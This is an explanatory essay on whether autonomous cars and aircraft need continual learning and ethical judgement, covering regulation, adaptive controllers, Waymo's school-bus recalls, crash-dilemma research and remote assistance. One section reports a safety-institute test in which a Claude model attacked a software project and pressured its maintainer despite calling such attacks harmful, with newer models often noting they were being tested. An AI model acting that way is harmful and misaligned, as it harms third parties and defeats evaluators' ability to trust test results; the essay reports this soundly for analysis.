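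Notes are much more compact. A car could record that delivery robots at a certain crossing always wait for traffic, and retrieve the note whenever it returned there. Robotaxis already do something similar with maps, which engineers can correct without changing the model. But a note can be wrong, and a car that relies on it may stop checking whether the robots are waiting. A new note also changes how the car behaves, so a frozen model with a growing memory is no longer quite the system engineers tested.

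Test-time training has produced large gains on puzzles. In 2024, Ekin Akyürek and colleagues briefly trained a language model on the worked examples that come with each ARC puzzle, making it up to six times as accurate as a model fine-tuned in the ordinary way. A car on an unfamiliar street has no such correct answers to learn from. That may be one reason SparseDrive, the driving model trained in Boston, recovered less than half of its lost performance when it adjusted itself during tests in Singapore.

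### Why regulators want a frozen model

A regulator approves a vehicle based on tests of a particular version of its AI model. Once the model's parameters change, the test results describe a version that is no longer in use. If each car in a fleet of 4,000 learned from its own trips, the fleet would soon be running 4,000 different models, none of them tested in its current form.

European aviation guidance reflects this reasoning. The second issue of EASA's concept paper on AI, published in March 2024, covers models that are "frozen" at approval and excludes online learning, its term for learning in operation. For now, it also accepts no learned components, even frozen ones, at the two highest levels of criticality. So a developer who wants to give a neural network sole control of an airliner faces a barrier even if the network is frozen.

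EASA's proposed regulation of November 2025 also excludes online learning, along with systems whose failure could be catastrophic, according to 120magl's *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, a guide for drone operators. The concept paper's third issue, which EASA (2026) released for comment in June, adds reinforcement learning. A developer can train a controller by trial and error in a simulator and freeze it before approval, so this addition does not amount to permission to learn in flight. EASA's announcement of the issue doesn't mention learning in operation.

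The agency does expect the people responsible for a system to keep learning about it. In a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) suggests asking applicants how they will detect data drift, a growing difference between the conditions in service and those in the training data. It also warns that AI systems may be sensitive to model updates, so a retrained version needs new evidence. This creates a cycle of monitoring, retraining, testing and approval, which is safer than letting each aircraft change itself but could be slow.

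A regulator could shorten the cycle by approving a plan for future changes along with the product. The US Food and Drug Administration already does this for some medical devices that contain AI. The manufacturer states what it may change and which tests each new version has to pass. A similar plan could, for example, let an airline's landing software learn to recognise new runways without the regulator having to approve everything else again.

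### Controllers that adjust themselves in flight

Aviation has had self-adjusting controllers for more than 60 years, and the most famous accident involving one shows what regulators are afraid of. NASA's X-15 was a rocket plane that flew to the edge of space, where the air is so thin that control surfaces hardly work. A flight controller moves a surface in proportion to the error it is correcting:

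surface movement = gain × error

The effect of that movement grows with dynamic pressure, ½ρv², where ρ is the air's density and v is the airspeed. If the dynamic pressure rises tenfold, the same gain produces ten times the correction, and the aircraft may overshoot, correct too far the other way and begin to oscillate.

One of the three X-15s had a controller called the MH-96 that set its own gain. It raised the gain until the aircraft started to oscillate slightly, then backed off. This gave good control in both thin and thick air without measuring the air, and it worked on dozens of flights.

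On 15 November 1967, Michael Adams took that aircraft to 266,000 feet. An electrical disturbance from an experiment aboard had distracted him, and he seems to have mistaken the roll shown on an instrument for heading. The aircraft turned sideways and went into a spin at five times the speed of sound. It came out of the spin upside down in a steep dive, still high enough that Adams might have recovered. But the controller had begun a large oscillation, which kept it from lowering its gain as the air thickened. The swings grew past 15 g, the aircraft broke up at about 62,000 feet, and Adams was killed.

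The MH-96 adjusted a few gains by a rule that its designers understood well, and it contained no neural network. It did not start the emergency, but it still failed when the pilot most needed it, in a condition that the rule did not cover. Engineers later simulated the flight with a modern adaptive controller, designed around a mathematical proof of stability, and found that the controller kept the aircraft under control. The result is encouraging, but the engineers knew in advance which accident they had to prevent.

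NASA tested neural networks for the same job in the 2000s, on a heavily modified F-15. After battle damage or a jammed control surface, a network was meant to learn how the aircraft now responded and correct the controller's commands. Engineers simulated the damage in flight, so the pilot could switch everything back to normal.

In one series of tests, they locked one of the two horizontal tail surfaces in place, which made the aircraft roll whenever the pilot tried to pitch. Adaptation generally improved the pitch response, but the pilot tended to get into a rolling oscillation because the pilot and the network were both correcting the same motion. In another series, they made the aircraft less stable in pitch. Adaptation restored some of the stability, but the network kept changing for as long as the pilot was manoeuvring.

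These results show that a network can compensate for a failure in flight without being given any information about it. They also show that a person learning to handle a damaged aircraft has to deal with a controller whose behaviour is changing too, a difficulty that a test of the network alone would miss.

More recent designs let much less of the system change. In 2022, Michael O'Connell and colleagues at Caltech described Neural-Fly, a controller for small drones that estimates the force of the wind as

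force ≈ φ(x) a

where x is the drone's current state. The function φ is a neural network that learns general patterns of air flow from 12 minutes of flight data and then stays frozen. Only a, a short list of coefficients, changes in flight. The drone followed its course in winds of up to 12 m/s, about twice as strong as any in its training, with errors two and a half to four times smaller than those of leading alternatives. O'Connell and colleagues could also prove a limit on the error, under stated assumptions, which nobody can do for a large network that is free to change everywhere.

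This kind of adaptation would have helped the crew of Qantas Flight 32 with finding out how their damaged A380 responded to its controls, but not with deciding to leave the fuel where it was. Adaptive flight controllers learn how the aircraft moves, and they can measure their errors immediately because the aircraft either follows the command or doesn't. A system learning what a new road sign means, or which prompts to distrust, has no such measure.

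### Waymo and the stopped school buses

Robotaxi companies rely on fleet retraining and other software updates, and Waymo's trouble with school buses is the best public test of how well these updates work. In most of the United States, drivers must stop and stay stopped while a school bus is flashing its red lights or has its stop arm extended. Waymo explains what went wrong in its recall report, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

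Waymo's cars already had a feature that moved them out of the way of priority vehicles, including buses. In August 2025 the company released software that predicted other road users' intentions in a new way. This software could classify a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car could then drive on while the stop arm was still out.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 August 2025 | Waymo releases the new software, which reaches most cars in mid-September |
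| 22 September | In the first known case, a car slows to 5 mph and then passes a bus |
| October | Waymo's engineers find the cause, and NHTSA opens an investigation |
| 30 October | Waymo decides on an urgent fix |
| 5 to 17 November | The fix reaches every affected car |
| 10 December | Waymo files a recall of 3,067 vehicles |
| 6 November 2026 | NHTSA opens a query into whether the fix worked |

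The fault came from new predictions combining badly with an older feature, so it was not catastrophic forgetting in the strict sense. But the practical effect was similar, because an update to one skill damaged another. Every retraining of a fleet carries this risk, and the only protection is to repeat the old tests, including tests of behaviour that nobody meant to change.

Waymo responded reasonably quickly, finishing the fleet update 56 days after the first known case and 18 days after deciding to issue the fix. It also found the first case through its own monitoring, without a complaint from the police. But thousands of cars had the same fault during those weeks. Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions linked to the fault.

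The update stopped the cars from prioritizing getting out of the way over staying put, and made other improvements around school buses. In December 2025 Waymo said it believed the software had meaningfully improved performance (Shepardson, 2025, *Waymo to Issue Recall Over Self-Driving Vehicles Driving Past Stopped School Buses*). But The Robot Report describes a letter in which Austin's school district counted 19 illegal passes since the start of the school year, five of them after Waymo had assured the district that updates would solve the problem. In one case a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. Atlanta's schools recorded six more violations, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

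The violations continued in the new year. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of one in Austin on 12 January. The car stopped correctly, before any other vehicle did, and drove on only after a remote helper wrongly told it the bus's signals were not active. This was evidently a different fault from the one Waymo had fixed, and retraining the car to stop would not have prevented it.

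In November 2026 NHTSA opened its query, which covers 2,895 vehicles. The agency says most of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025, when the fix was complete. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). The query begins an inquiry and is not a finding. The public version of the filing withholds the total number of incidents.

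NHTSA's statement that most of the incidents came after the fix can mislead, because the period after the fix was much longer. The faulty software was in wide use for about nine weeks, while the year that followed contained roughly 36 weeks of school. Suppose, with invented figures, that the cars passed three buses a week before the fix and one a week after it. That would make 27 incidents before and 36 after, so most would have come after the fix even though it cut the weekly rate by two-thirds. The fleet was also growing and school districts were watching more closely, which could have raised the later count further.

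A fix that left a third of such incidents would be a poor one, because a driver who has stopped for a school bus only has to wait. Waymo's reply doesn't establish that the problem is over, since a car gets a citation only if a camera or police officer catches it and somebody decides to issue one. Summer holidays also account for part of the time since March. Still, several months of term without a citation would be a real improvement on the 12 in seven weeks of autumn 2025. If the company's statement is right, the fleet did learn, but it took about half a year and more than one attempt.

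Human drivers usually need less correction. Austin's school officials said in late 2025 that about 98% of the drivers their bus cameras caught did not get a second citation. Comparing that figure with Waymo's record somewhat overstates how well people learn, because one person meets few school buses in a year. When NHTSA opened its first investigation in October 2025, Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, roughly what 150 Americans drive in a year. Counted as one driver, the fleet has far more chances to repeat the offense. People in general have not learned to stop for school buses very well either. Five human drivers passed the same bus as the Waymo car on 12 January.

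When a fleet fix works, it reaches every car within days, including cars that have never encountered a school bus, whereas ticketing one human driver teaches other drivers nothing. The fleet's disadvantage is that engineers have to find the cause, and they may fix the particular fault without teaching the general lesson. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reported on 30 November 2026 that Waymo was recalling all 4,488 of its vehicles because they had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. A person who had learned to stay stopped for a school bus would probably realize that the same applies to a police officer. The two faults look like the same mistake from outside, though they may have unrelated causes in the software.

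The other recall that day also followed an update aimed at very similar failures. Waymo recalled cars for entering closed freeway lanes five months after it had updated its cars to deal with freeway construction zones.

A company that can't fix its model quickly can still limit the danger. When Waymo found that its cars might drive into standing water on faster roads, it tightened the weather limits on its service and updated its maps while it worked on a permanent fix, according to NHTSA's recall notice. Similarly, keeping the cars away from school bus routes in the morning and afternoon would have reduced the number of rides, but it would have worked from the first day.

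### Measuring whether a frozen model goes stale

Developers could find out fairly cheaply how much a road vehicle loses by not learning in operation. They would keep an old version of the software and run it every month alongside the current version, in simulation, on the newest scenes from the fleet. If the old version's failure rate stayed level for a year, the world would be changing too slowly to matter. If it climbed within weeks, the developer would have to retrain faster than that or let the cars learn in operation. The scenes should include some that are deliberately new, such as a temporary traffic sign that a city introduces for the trial, and ordinary drivers should face the same signs for comparison.

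Regulators could judge a fleet fix by its failure rate per encounter instead of a count of incidents. Waymo's cars record every school bus they encounter, so the company should be able to supply the figures. Suppose, for example, that the faulty software illegally passed one bus in every 500 encounters. About 1,500 encounters without a violation would then give 95% confidence that the new software does better, and about 30,000 would give the same confidence that its failure rate is below one in 10,000. The developer should also repeat all the old tests, because the school-bus fault began with an update.

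For aircraft, the comparison should be done in a simulator. Examiners would damage the simulated aircraft in ways its designers had not modelled, then have a fixed controller, an adaptive controller and experienced crews each try to land it. Some trials should use a healthy aircraft with a faulty sensor, because an adaptive controller might then correct for damage that doesn't exist. Adaptation would be justified only if it saved clearly more damaged aircraft than it lost healthy ones, with both counts weighted by how often such damage and sensor faults occur in service.

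## Whether a vehicle needs ethical judgement

People who say a vehicle needs ethical judgement may mean that it must choose whom to hit in an unavoidable crash. They may also mean that it must divide small risks fairly in ordinary driving, such as when deciding how much room to leave a cyclist, or that it must know when to break a rule. The choice of whom to hit has received the most attention, but the other two decisions arise far more often.

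### The Moral Machine

*The Moral Machine Experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) is the largest study of such crashes. Visitors to its website, which opened in June 2016, chose whether a driverless car should stay on course and kill one group or swerve and kill another. The dilemmas came in sets of 13, nearly all drawn from about 26 million combinations. They varied nine factors: species, number, age, sex, fitness, social status, whether the potential victims were passengers or pedestrians, whether the pedestrians were crossing legally, and whether the car had to swerve. About 2.3 million people made nearly 40 million choices.

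The dilemmas varied several factors at once, so the researchers could estimate the effect of each one averaged over the others. The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Young characters were 49 percentage points more likely to be spared than old ones, which means people chose the young about three times in four.

Visitors' own age, sex, income, education, politics and religion had little effect on their choices, but their country had more. The preference for the young was weaker in a group of countries that included Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia. In Latin America and some countries with French influence, people more strongly favoured women and the physically fit. People in countries with greater economic inequality were more inclined to spare high-status characters.

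Critics object that these dilemmas hardly ever happen. Scientific American's *Survey Polls the World* calls the starkest form "thankfully rare" and suggests that self-driving cars may make it rarer. Awad and colleagues reply that nobody knows how rare it is, since drivers who die cannot report a dilemma and survivors may not realise they faced one. They add that society should agree on an answer beforehand, even if it is seldom needed. Their argument is a good reason to have a policy, but not to spend much engineering effort on it.

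The dilemmas also assume that the car identifies everyone correctly and that the outcome is certain, which Awad and colleagues admit is unrealistic. Hölzer (2025), in *Enter Technico*, notes that current systems cannot reliably detect age, sex or social status, and cannot always count the people in a group.

Another objection is that a popular preference isn't a moral standard. The preference may even depend on how researchers ask about it. Bigman and Gray (2020) surveyed 2,352 people in Britain and the United States for *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*. Of the participants who had to choose between killing men and killing women, 87.7% spared the women, but 97.9% of those who could also choose to treat both groups equally did so.

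The Moral Machine's researchers replied that equal treatment was the only option whose wording did not mention killing. They also had data from 585,531 visitors who had used sliders to state how much each factor should matter, with the midpoint meaning not at all. These visitors still leaned clearly towards saving the young. But they mostly wanted the car to ignore social status, although their choices in the dilemmas had favoured people of high status.

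Sources disagree even about how many people prefer to save more lives. The philosopher Norbert Paulo and the legal scholar Lando Kirchmair reported in a 2025 book that 81.6% of participants in Bigman and Gray's second survey wanted to save the larger group even when they could choose equality. Hölzer found the figures reversed in the supplementary data. Paulo and Kirchmair are probably right, because saving more lives was the most popular answer in the first survey, and Bigman and Gray say that only the question about lawbreakers produced a substantially different result in the second.

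Defenders of such surveys would use them to inform decisions, rather than have a car obey them directly. Awad and colleagues say policymakers need not follow the public but should know when a policy will anger it. Paulo and Kirchmair propose combining public preferences with established moral theories, and using human rights to break a tie. Surveys disagree about age, for instance, and so do the theories. A utilitarian might favour the young because they have more years ahead of them, while a Kantian would reject any such distinction. The right not to suffer discrimination then breaks the tie in favour of ignoring age.

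### The German answer

Before the Moral Machine results appeared, Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) had prohibited "any distinction based on personal features" such as age or gender when an accident is unavoidable. It put human life above animals and property. It also prohibited offsetting victims against one another, but said general programming to reduce the number of injuries might be justifiable.

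The commission thought that any programmed choice between one life and another would be open to ethical question. Under German law, a driver who kills one person to save several acts unlawfully but may not be culpable. A court decides whether the driver is culpable after the event, when the circumstances are known, but a programmer has to decide what the vehicle will do before they arise. The commission therefore wanted developers to prevent such dilemmas by limiting where vehicles operate, improving their brakes and making them drive defensively.

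A 2021 law made part of this a requirement for driverless vehicles. As Hölzer describes it, the accident-avoidance system must be designed to avoid and reduce harm and give human life the highest priority. If it cannot avoid endangering one person or another, it must not weigh them by personal characteristics. A car that followed the preference for the young found in the Moral Machine experiment would break this law. Awad and colleagues predict a strong public backlash the first time a car sacrifices children under a policy that ignores age.

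Hölzer, who works on the ethics of automated driving at Mercedes-Benz, recommends braking by default instead of swerving. A United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping already comes close to this. It allows a car to swerve only if swerving is at least as safe for everyone as braking, will not cause a collision with someone else, and will not force another vehicle to brake unmanageably hard.

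Braking reduces the speed of impact even when it cannot prevent the crash. A car travelling at 50 km/h that brakes at 8 m/s² over the last 10 metres will hit at about 21 km/h. Braking doesn't require identifying who is in front of the car, and it doesn't endanger anyone in the next lane. Unavoidable crashes are therefore a weak argument for giving a vehicle ethical judgement, because a simple rule to brake, which people can debate beforehand, covers most of them.

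### Sharing out small risks

A car that moves away from a cyclist may come closer to oncoming traffic, so it redistributes risk even when nobody is hurt. Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, wrote planning software that does this openly. The planner generates many possible paths and calculates a risk for every road user on each one:

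risk = probability of a collision × harm if it happens

The software scores harm from 0 for no injury to 1 for the worst possible. It estimates the score from speed, mass, angle and point of impact, using a model fitted to US crash records. Mass matters because the lighter party's speed changes more. If a 1,500 kg car hits a cyclist who weighs 90 kg with the bicycle, the cyclist undergoes about 94% of the combined change in speed and the car about 6%. The model ignores age and gender, as the German rules require.

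The planner first rejects paths that exceed a maximum acceptable risk, if it has an alternative. It then compares the remaining paths on comfort, progress and a risk cost that combines four principles:

- minimise the average risk to everyone
- keep the differences between people's risks small
- minimise the greatest harm that anyone could suffer, however unlikely it is
- give somewhat less weight to the risk of a person who is responsible for the danger.

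These principles can conflict. Suppose a car can either pass close to a cyclist or move out towards an oncoming car. The figures below are invented, and the collision probabilities are far higher than in normal traffic to keep the arithmetic simple.

| | Pass close to the cyclist | Move towards the oncoming car |
|---|---|---|
| Risk to the cyclist | 0.5% × 0.8 = 0.0040 | 0 |
| Risk to the car's passenger | 0.5% × 0.02 = 0.0001 | 1% × 0.3 = 0.0030 |
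| Risk to the oncoming driver | 0 | 1% × 0.3 = 0.0030 |
| **Total risk** | **0.0041** | **0.0060** |
| **Highest risk to one person** | **0.0040** | **0.0030** |
| **Greatest possible harm** | **0.8** | **0.3** |

A car that minimises total risk passes close to the cyclist, while one that protects the worst-off person moves further out, whether that person is the one facing the highest risk or the greatest harm. If the car can wait behind the cyclist, the limit on acceptable risk should make it wait.

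When the principles disagree, their weights determine which path the vehicle takes. The greatest harm is not multiplied by a probability, so it differs by 0.5 between these two paths, while the average risk differs by only about 0.0006. With equal weights, the rule about the greatest harm would override all the others. Geisslinger and colleagues therefore shrink the greatest harm by raising it to a power, γ. At γ = 30, a harm of 0.8 becomes about 0.0012, roughly the same size as the average risk. Setting γ is an ethical decision, although few members of the public could say what a value of 30 means. Geisslinger and colleagues leave such values to a future social consensus.

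They tested the planner in 2,000 simulated scenarios with equal weights. Compared with a planner that minimised only its own car's risk, it greatly reduced the highest risks to pedestrians and cyclists while adding little risk for the car's occupants. The difference was less clear in the few crashes that occurred. The other road users followed fixed paths, so the researchers did not test the principle about responsibility. That principle is also the hardest to apply because, as the researchers acknowledge, a pedestrian who runs into the road may be careless or fleeing an attacker.

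Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, object that this planner calculates everyone's risk from the car's own point of view. An automated car overtaking in another driver's blind spot may accurately predict what that driver will do, while the driver doesn't know the car is there. Tolksdorf and colleagues built a planner that also estimates how predictable the car's movements are to others. In one merging scene, the car accelerated into a narrow gap when the other drivers could predict its path well, and waited for a larger gap when they could not.

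The researchers ran it in 683 simulated scenarios. A car that balanced its own view of the risk against the others' views faced 7.5% to 8.7% more risk than one that considered only its own view, while the risk per other road user was 8.4% to 22.3% lower. A car that considered only the others' views produced the highest overall risk, because it exposed itself to so much danger. The researchers had to assign the other drivers' uncertainty by hand, since models that estimate it are still rudimentary.

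Both studies show that software can distribute risk according to explicit principles, at least in simulation. The car doesn't have to work out what is fair, but someone has to choose the weights, and the car has to estimate the risks accurately.

### When to break a rule

A car stuck behind a broken-down van may have to cross a solid line to get past. In aviation, Holbrook and colleagues argue that things go well because people adjust sensibly to the situation, not because they follow rules and procedures.

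Under US law, a pilot in an emergency that requires immediate action may deviate from any of the general flight rules "to the extent required to meet that emergency" (eCFR's *§ 91.3 Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command*). The regulator can demand a written report afterwards. eCFR's *§ 107.21 In-flight emergency* gives the same power to the remote pilot of a small drone. The law relies on a person to judge which rules to break and to answer for that decision, because it doesn't list the emergencies or the rules a pilot may break in each one.

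A programmer could copy the wording into a specification, but the software would still have to decide whether there was an emergency and how large a deviation it required. Suppose smoke fills the cabin of an aircraft waiting for permission to descend. Descending at once would get it to a runway sooner but may take it through another aircraft's path. The software has to estimate how fast the fire is spreading and where the other aircraft is, then decide whether landing sooner is worth the risk of a collision.

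Germany's 2021 law is more cautious for cars. If a driverless vehicle can continue only by breaking a traffic rule, it must put itself in a minimal risk condition and propose a manoeuvre to a human supervisor, who decides whether to allow it. This works for a car behind a broken-down van, but it wouldn't work for an aircraft that has lost its engine and its radio link, because the aircraft can't stop in the air or contact a supervisor.

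Choosing where to put down a failing aircraft shows how much designers can settle beforehand. The captain of US Airways Flight 1549 had a river within reach, where few other people were at risk. Now suppose a pilotless air taxi with one passenger loses power over a town, and can try for an empty field or land on a busy road. The expected deaths, again invented, are as follows:

| | Field | Road |
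|---|---|---|
| Aboard | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| On the ground | 0.10 | 0.15 |

The field is dangerous because the aircraft might fall short and hit a house. If every life counts equally, the road is better, with 0.17 expected deaths against 0.20. But the passenger agreed to fly and the people on the ground did not, so a regulator might give the people on the ground a greater weight, w. The two options are equally bad when

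0.10 + 0.10w = 0.02 + 0.15w

which gives w = 1.6. Above that, the aircraft should try for the field.

Designers can settle w in advance, which fits Hobbs and Li's case for ethical use of AI instead of an ethical AI. The aircraft has to estimate the other numbers in flight, because they depend on the wind, the traffic and whether children are playing in the field that day. If it gets those wrong, it will make a bad moral choice even with good values. Some considerations will also have no weight because nobody thought of them, such as a full petrol tanker parked beside the field. Judgement in the moment matters most in these cases, and much of it is common sense and causal reasoning.

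### How language models judge and how they act

Developers might leave such unforeseen cases to a language model, since its training data include much writing about right and wrong. In *The Moral Machine Experiment on Large Language Models* (2024), Kazuhiro Takemoto gave the Moral Machine's dilemmas to four models, including OpenAI's GPT-4. Like people, the models generally preferred to save humans over animals and more lives over fewer, but their preferences were often more extreme. A 2025 follow-up by Muhammad Shahrul Zaim bin Ahmad and Takemoto covered 52 models. Among open models, larger ones tended to answer more like people, but newer versions of a model were not consistently closer to human answers than older ones.

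*Large Language Models Show Amplified Cognitive Biases in Moral Decision-Making* (Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder, 2025) reports a more worrying weakness. The models favoured doing nothing more strongly than people did. Most of them also tended to answer "no", so rewording a question could reverse their decision. Such a model might answer "no" both when asked whether to swerve and when asked whether to stay in lane. The models tested were much weaker than the best of late 2026, so the results don't show how current ones would answer.

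A model can judge an act correctly and still do the wrong thing, so good answers would not be enough. In a July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute replayed the scenario for *Investigating Alignment Failures in AISI's Incident* (October 2026). The model did not attack less often when told that its target was a real, unrelated person, yet when researchers asked it separately, it often said that such an attack would be harmful.

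The institute had turned off the model's cyber safeguards, and it says no harm resulted. Attacking a software project is also very different from driving, so the test doesn't show how often a vehicle would act against its stated judgement. But it shows that interviewing a model cannot replace testing its behaviour. The Alpamayo driving models had a similar gap between their written reasoning and their planned paths. Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so it is hard to tell how much their behaviour would improve outside a test.

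In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic studied when ethical training carries over to new situations. They trained older Claude models to advise people facing ethical dilemmas. This reduced a model's own misbehaviour to about zero on a test that put it in fictional dilemmas, although giving advice is quite different from acting. Training on stories about AIs that behave well also helped, as did training on documents explaining how Anthropic wants Claude to act and why. Training on cases like those in the test improved test scores but not the results of separate audits.

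If this applies to vehicles, a car trained on a long list of crash dilemmas may handle only those dilemmas well. Training it on the reasons behind good decisions might work better, but Anthropic doesn't treat the problem as solved. In December 2026 Jack Lindsey of its interpretability team, which studies the inner workings of models, wrote in *Interpretability Team Priorities Update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

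### Who answers for the decision

Some philosophers think that if a machine makes such decisions, nobody is to blame when one goes wrong. Andreas Matthias named this problem in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004). He argued that we can fairly hold people responsible for a machine only if they can predict and control its behaviour well enough. The makers of a learning machine cannot fully predict or control its behaviour, because that behaviour depends on what the machine has learned.

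In *Killer Robots* (2007), Robert Sparrow reached a similar conclusion about an autonomous weapon that commits a war crime. The programmers did not choose the target and may have warned that the weapon could attack the wrong one. The commanding officer did not control the choice either. Punishing the machine would be pointless because it cannot suffer. Sparrow concluded that using such weapons would be unethical because somebody must be responsible for deaths in war.

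Sven Nyholm disputes this view in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems* (2018). He argues that an automated car doesn't act independently, because it pursues goals that people gave it, under the supervision of people who can stop or change it. He considers those people responsible for the car much as a supervisor is responsible for a subordinate's work. The German commission reached a similar practical conclusion, that responsibility shifts from the driver to manufacturers, operators and the authorities that make infrastructure, policy and legal decisions.

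Matthias's argument is also weaker for a frozen model, which engineers can test at length before release. They can often predict roughly how many crashes there will be, even though they can't predict each one. A fleet that drives 200 million miles a year and has one serious crash every 10 million miles will have about 20 serious crashes a year. A company that puts the fleet on the road knowing this can fairly be made to pay for the damage.

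Compensation doesn't settle who deserves blame, though. In *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016), John Danaher argued that people will want to punish someone for a death even when no one deserves it. They may then blame whoever was closest. After the Uber crash in Tempe, prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company, while the operator in the car pleaded guilty to endangerment.

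If there were nobody in the car, an organisation would have to accept responsibility before the vehicle entered service. Better judgement would not change this, because even a vehicle that always chose well could not pay compensation or answer to a court.

### Judging decisions without an answer key

Examiners could test ethical judgement by comparing software with experienced drivers or pilots. Both would handle the same several hundred simulated situations, in which a rule and safety conflict or every action puts somebody at risk. A panel that included cyclists, passengers and residents would then watch the results and judge whether each decision was acceptable, without knowing whether a person or the software had made it. If the panel accepted about 90% of both sets of decisions, 400 situations would be enough to detect a difference of roughly 4 percentage points.

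Examiners would need two scores for rule-breaking, one for rules the vehicle broke without good reason and one for rules it followed when it should have broken them. They should also repeat some scenes with a pedestrian of a different age, sex or skin colour to check that the outcome stays the same. Other scenes should be repeated with the oncoming lane blocked, which should change the outcome.

Once a fleet is in service, regulators could check how it distributes risk among passengers, pedestrians and cyclists by comparing each group's near misses and injuries with those caused by human drivers on the same streets. Each group needs separate figures because a fleet could have fewer crashes overall but leave cyclists worse off.

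## How much of the missing judgement remote staff supply

Robotaxis have no human driver, but remote staff can watch a car's camera feeds and answer queries from its software. Cummings calls this work babysitting, while the companies call it advice. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) compares Aurora's remote staff to the dispatchers who advise human truck drivers. It is one of seven company replies to questions that US Senator Edward Markey sent in February 2026. The replies describe the work in some detail but omit the figures that would show how much the vehicles rely on human judgement.

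### What happens when a car requests help

Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) and the company's letter to Markey describe a request roughly as follows:

1. The car's software encounters something ambiguous, such as traffic cones in an unusual arrangement. It may send a request even if it could safely continue without one.
2. The request goes to an available helper who has trained for that type of question. The helper gets live video from the outside cameras and a 3D view of what the car has detected, and can rewind the video.
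3. The helper answers a question, such as which lane the cones close. They can also mark a lane as closed, ask the car to use a particular lane or, in the hardest cases, suggest a path.
4. The software checks the advice against its latest sensor data, then follows, delays or rejects it. In one of Waymo's examples, a car delays taking a suggested path because a cyclist is about to cross it.
5. If the car still can't continue, Waymo may send somebody to collect it.

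The software controls the car even while remote staff are helping. Staff take seconds on average to answer a request, and Waymo says the car resolves most requests itself before the answer arrives. They are therefore too slow to prevent an imminent collision. They can supply common sense for problems that can wait, but only if the software detects the problem, and a car that confidently misinterprets a scene won't send a request.

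Remote helpers also make decisions after a crash. When a Waymo car hit a student in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries, the car stopped in its lane almost immediately. The NTSB reports that a helper in Michigan called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb. In 2023, by contrast, a Cruise robotaxi pulled over on its own with a woman underneath it.

### Advice and remote driving

In remote driving, a person elsewhere steers, accelerates and brakes, so any delay in the video or the commands directly affects safety. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office on the companies' replies, cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. A car travelling at 50 km/h covers about 4 metres in that time. Delay matters less for advice, because the car checks it against current conditions before acting on it.

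| Company | Can remote staff drive the vehicle? | One-way delay |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | No, but they can move a stopped car at 2 mph | 150 ms in the US, 250 ms from abroad |
| Tesla | Yes, at up to 10 mph | Not disclosed |
| Aurora | No | Not disclosed |
| May Mobility | No | 100 to 140 ms |
| Nuro | No | 200 ms |
| Motional | No | 300 ms to staff, 80 ms back |
| Zoox | No | Up to 333 ms |

Waymo's 2 mph tool is for moving a stopped car from a lane on a fast road to the shoulder. The company says nobody has used it outside training. Tesla allows its staff to take over only when a car is nearly stationary and everything else has failed.

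Lambert (2026), in *Tesla remote operators keep crashing its 'Robotaxis,' data shows*, found that a remote operator was driving in five of Tesla's reported robotaxi crashes. In Dallas, an operator hit a parked SUV at 0.4 mph while trying to get past a concrete mixer. In Austin, another drove up a kerb and into a metal fence at 8 mph. The data consist of crash reports, so Lambert's point that every remote takeover in them ended in a collision doesn't show how often remote driving fails.

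Not having remote drivers also has a drawback. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) describes a Waymo car that stopped sideways across an Austin street after a mass shooting on 1 March and blocked an ambulance. A police officer had to scan a code on the car to contact Waymo, then climb in and drive it away. Waymo says the episode lasted under three minutes. The ambulance took another route, and police say there were no serious consequences. A remote driver might have cleared the street sooner, though in a crowd a mistake could injure someone even at low speed.

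### Vehicles per helper

The most informative figures on how often robotaxis need help date from November 2023, when Cruise told CNBC that its cars requested help about every four to five miles and that it had roughly one helper for every 15 to 20 cars. Its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, wrote that the cars were receiving remote assistance 2% to 4% of the time, and that the cars resolved many requests before a person had looked at them. At those rates, a helper would have been busy 30% to 80% of the time.

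Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that in February 2026 about 70 helpers were on duty at any time for 3,000 cars, or about 43 cars per helper. Some cars are always parked or charging, so each helper covered fewer than 43 cars on the road. The ratio has probably changed since then, because Herger's *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold* (2026) puts the fleet at 4,000 to 4,500 cars in October. Half of the helpers were in Arizona and Michigan and half in the Philippines. Only the American staff handled collisions and dealt with the police.

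Tesla told Markey that its helpers work in Austin and Palo Alto but did not say how many it has. Chinese regulators long required about one remote operator for every three cars but have since loosened the rule, according to the website Human Progress. The site argues that Waymo's much higher number of cars per operator shows that the cars handle the vast majority of situations without requesting human input.

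The ratio doesn't show that. Waymo's cars were driving about 4 million miles a week, or about 340 miles for each hour a helper was on duty. If each request took 30 seconds and helpers spent half their time on requests, each helper would handle 60 an hour, or about one for every six miles driven. That is not much less often than at Cruise. If helpers were mostly idle, the rate could be far lower.

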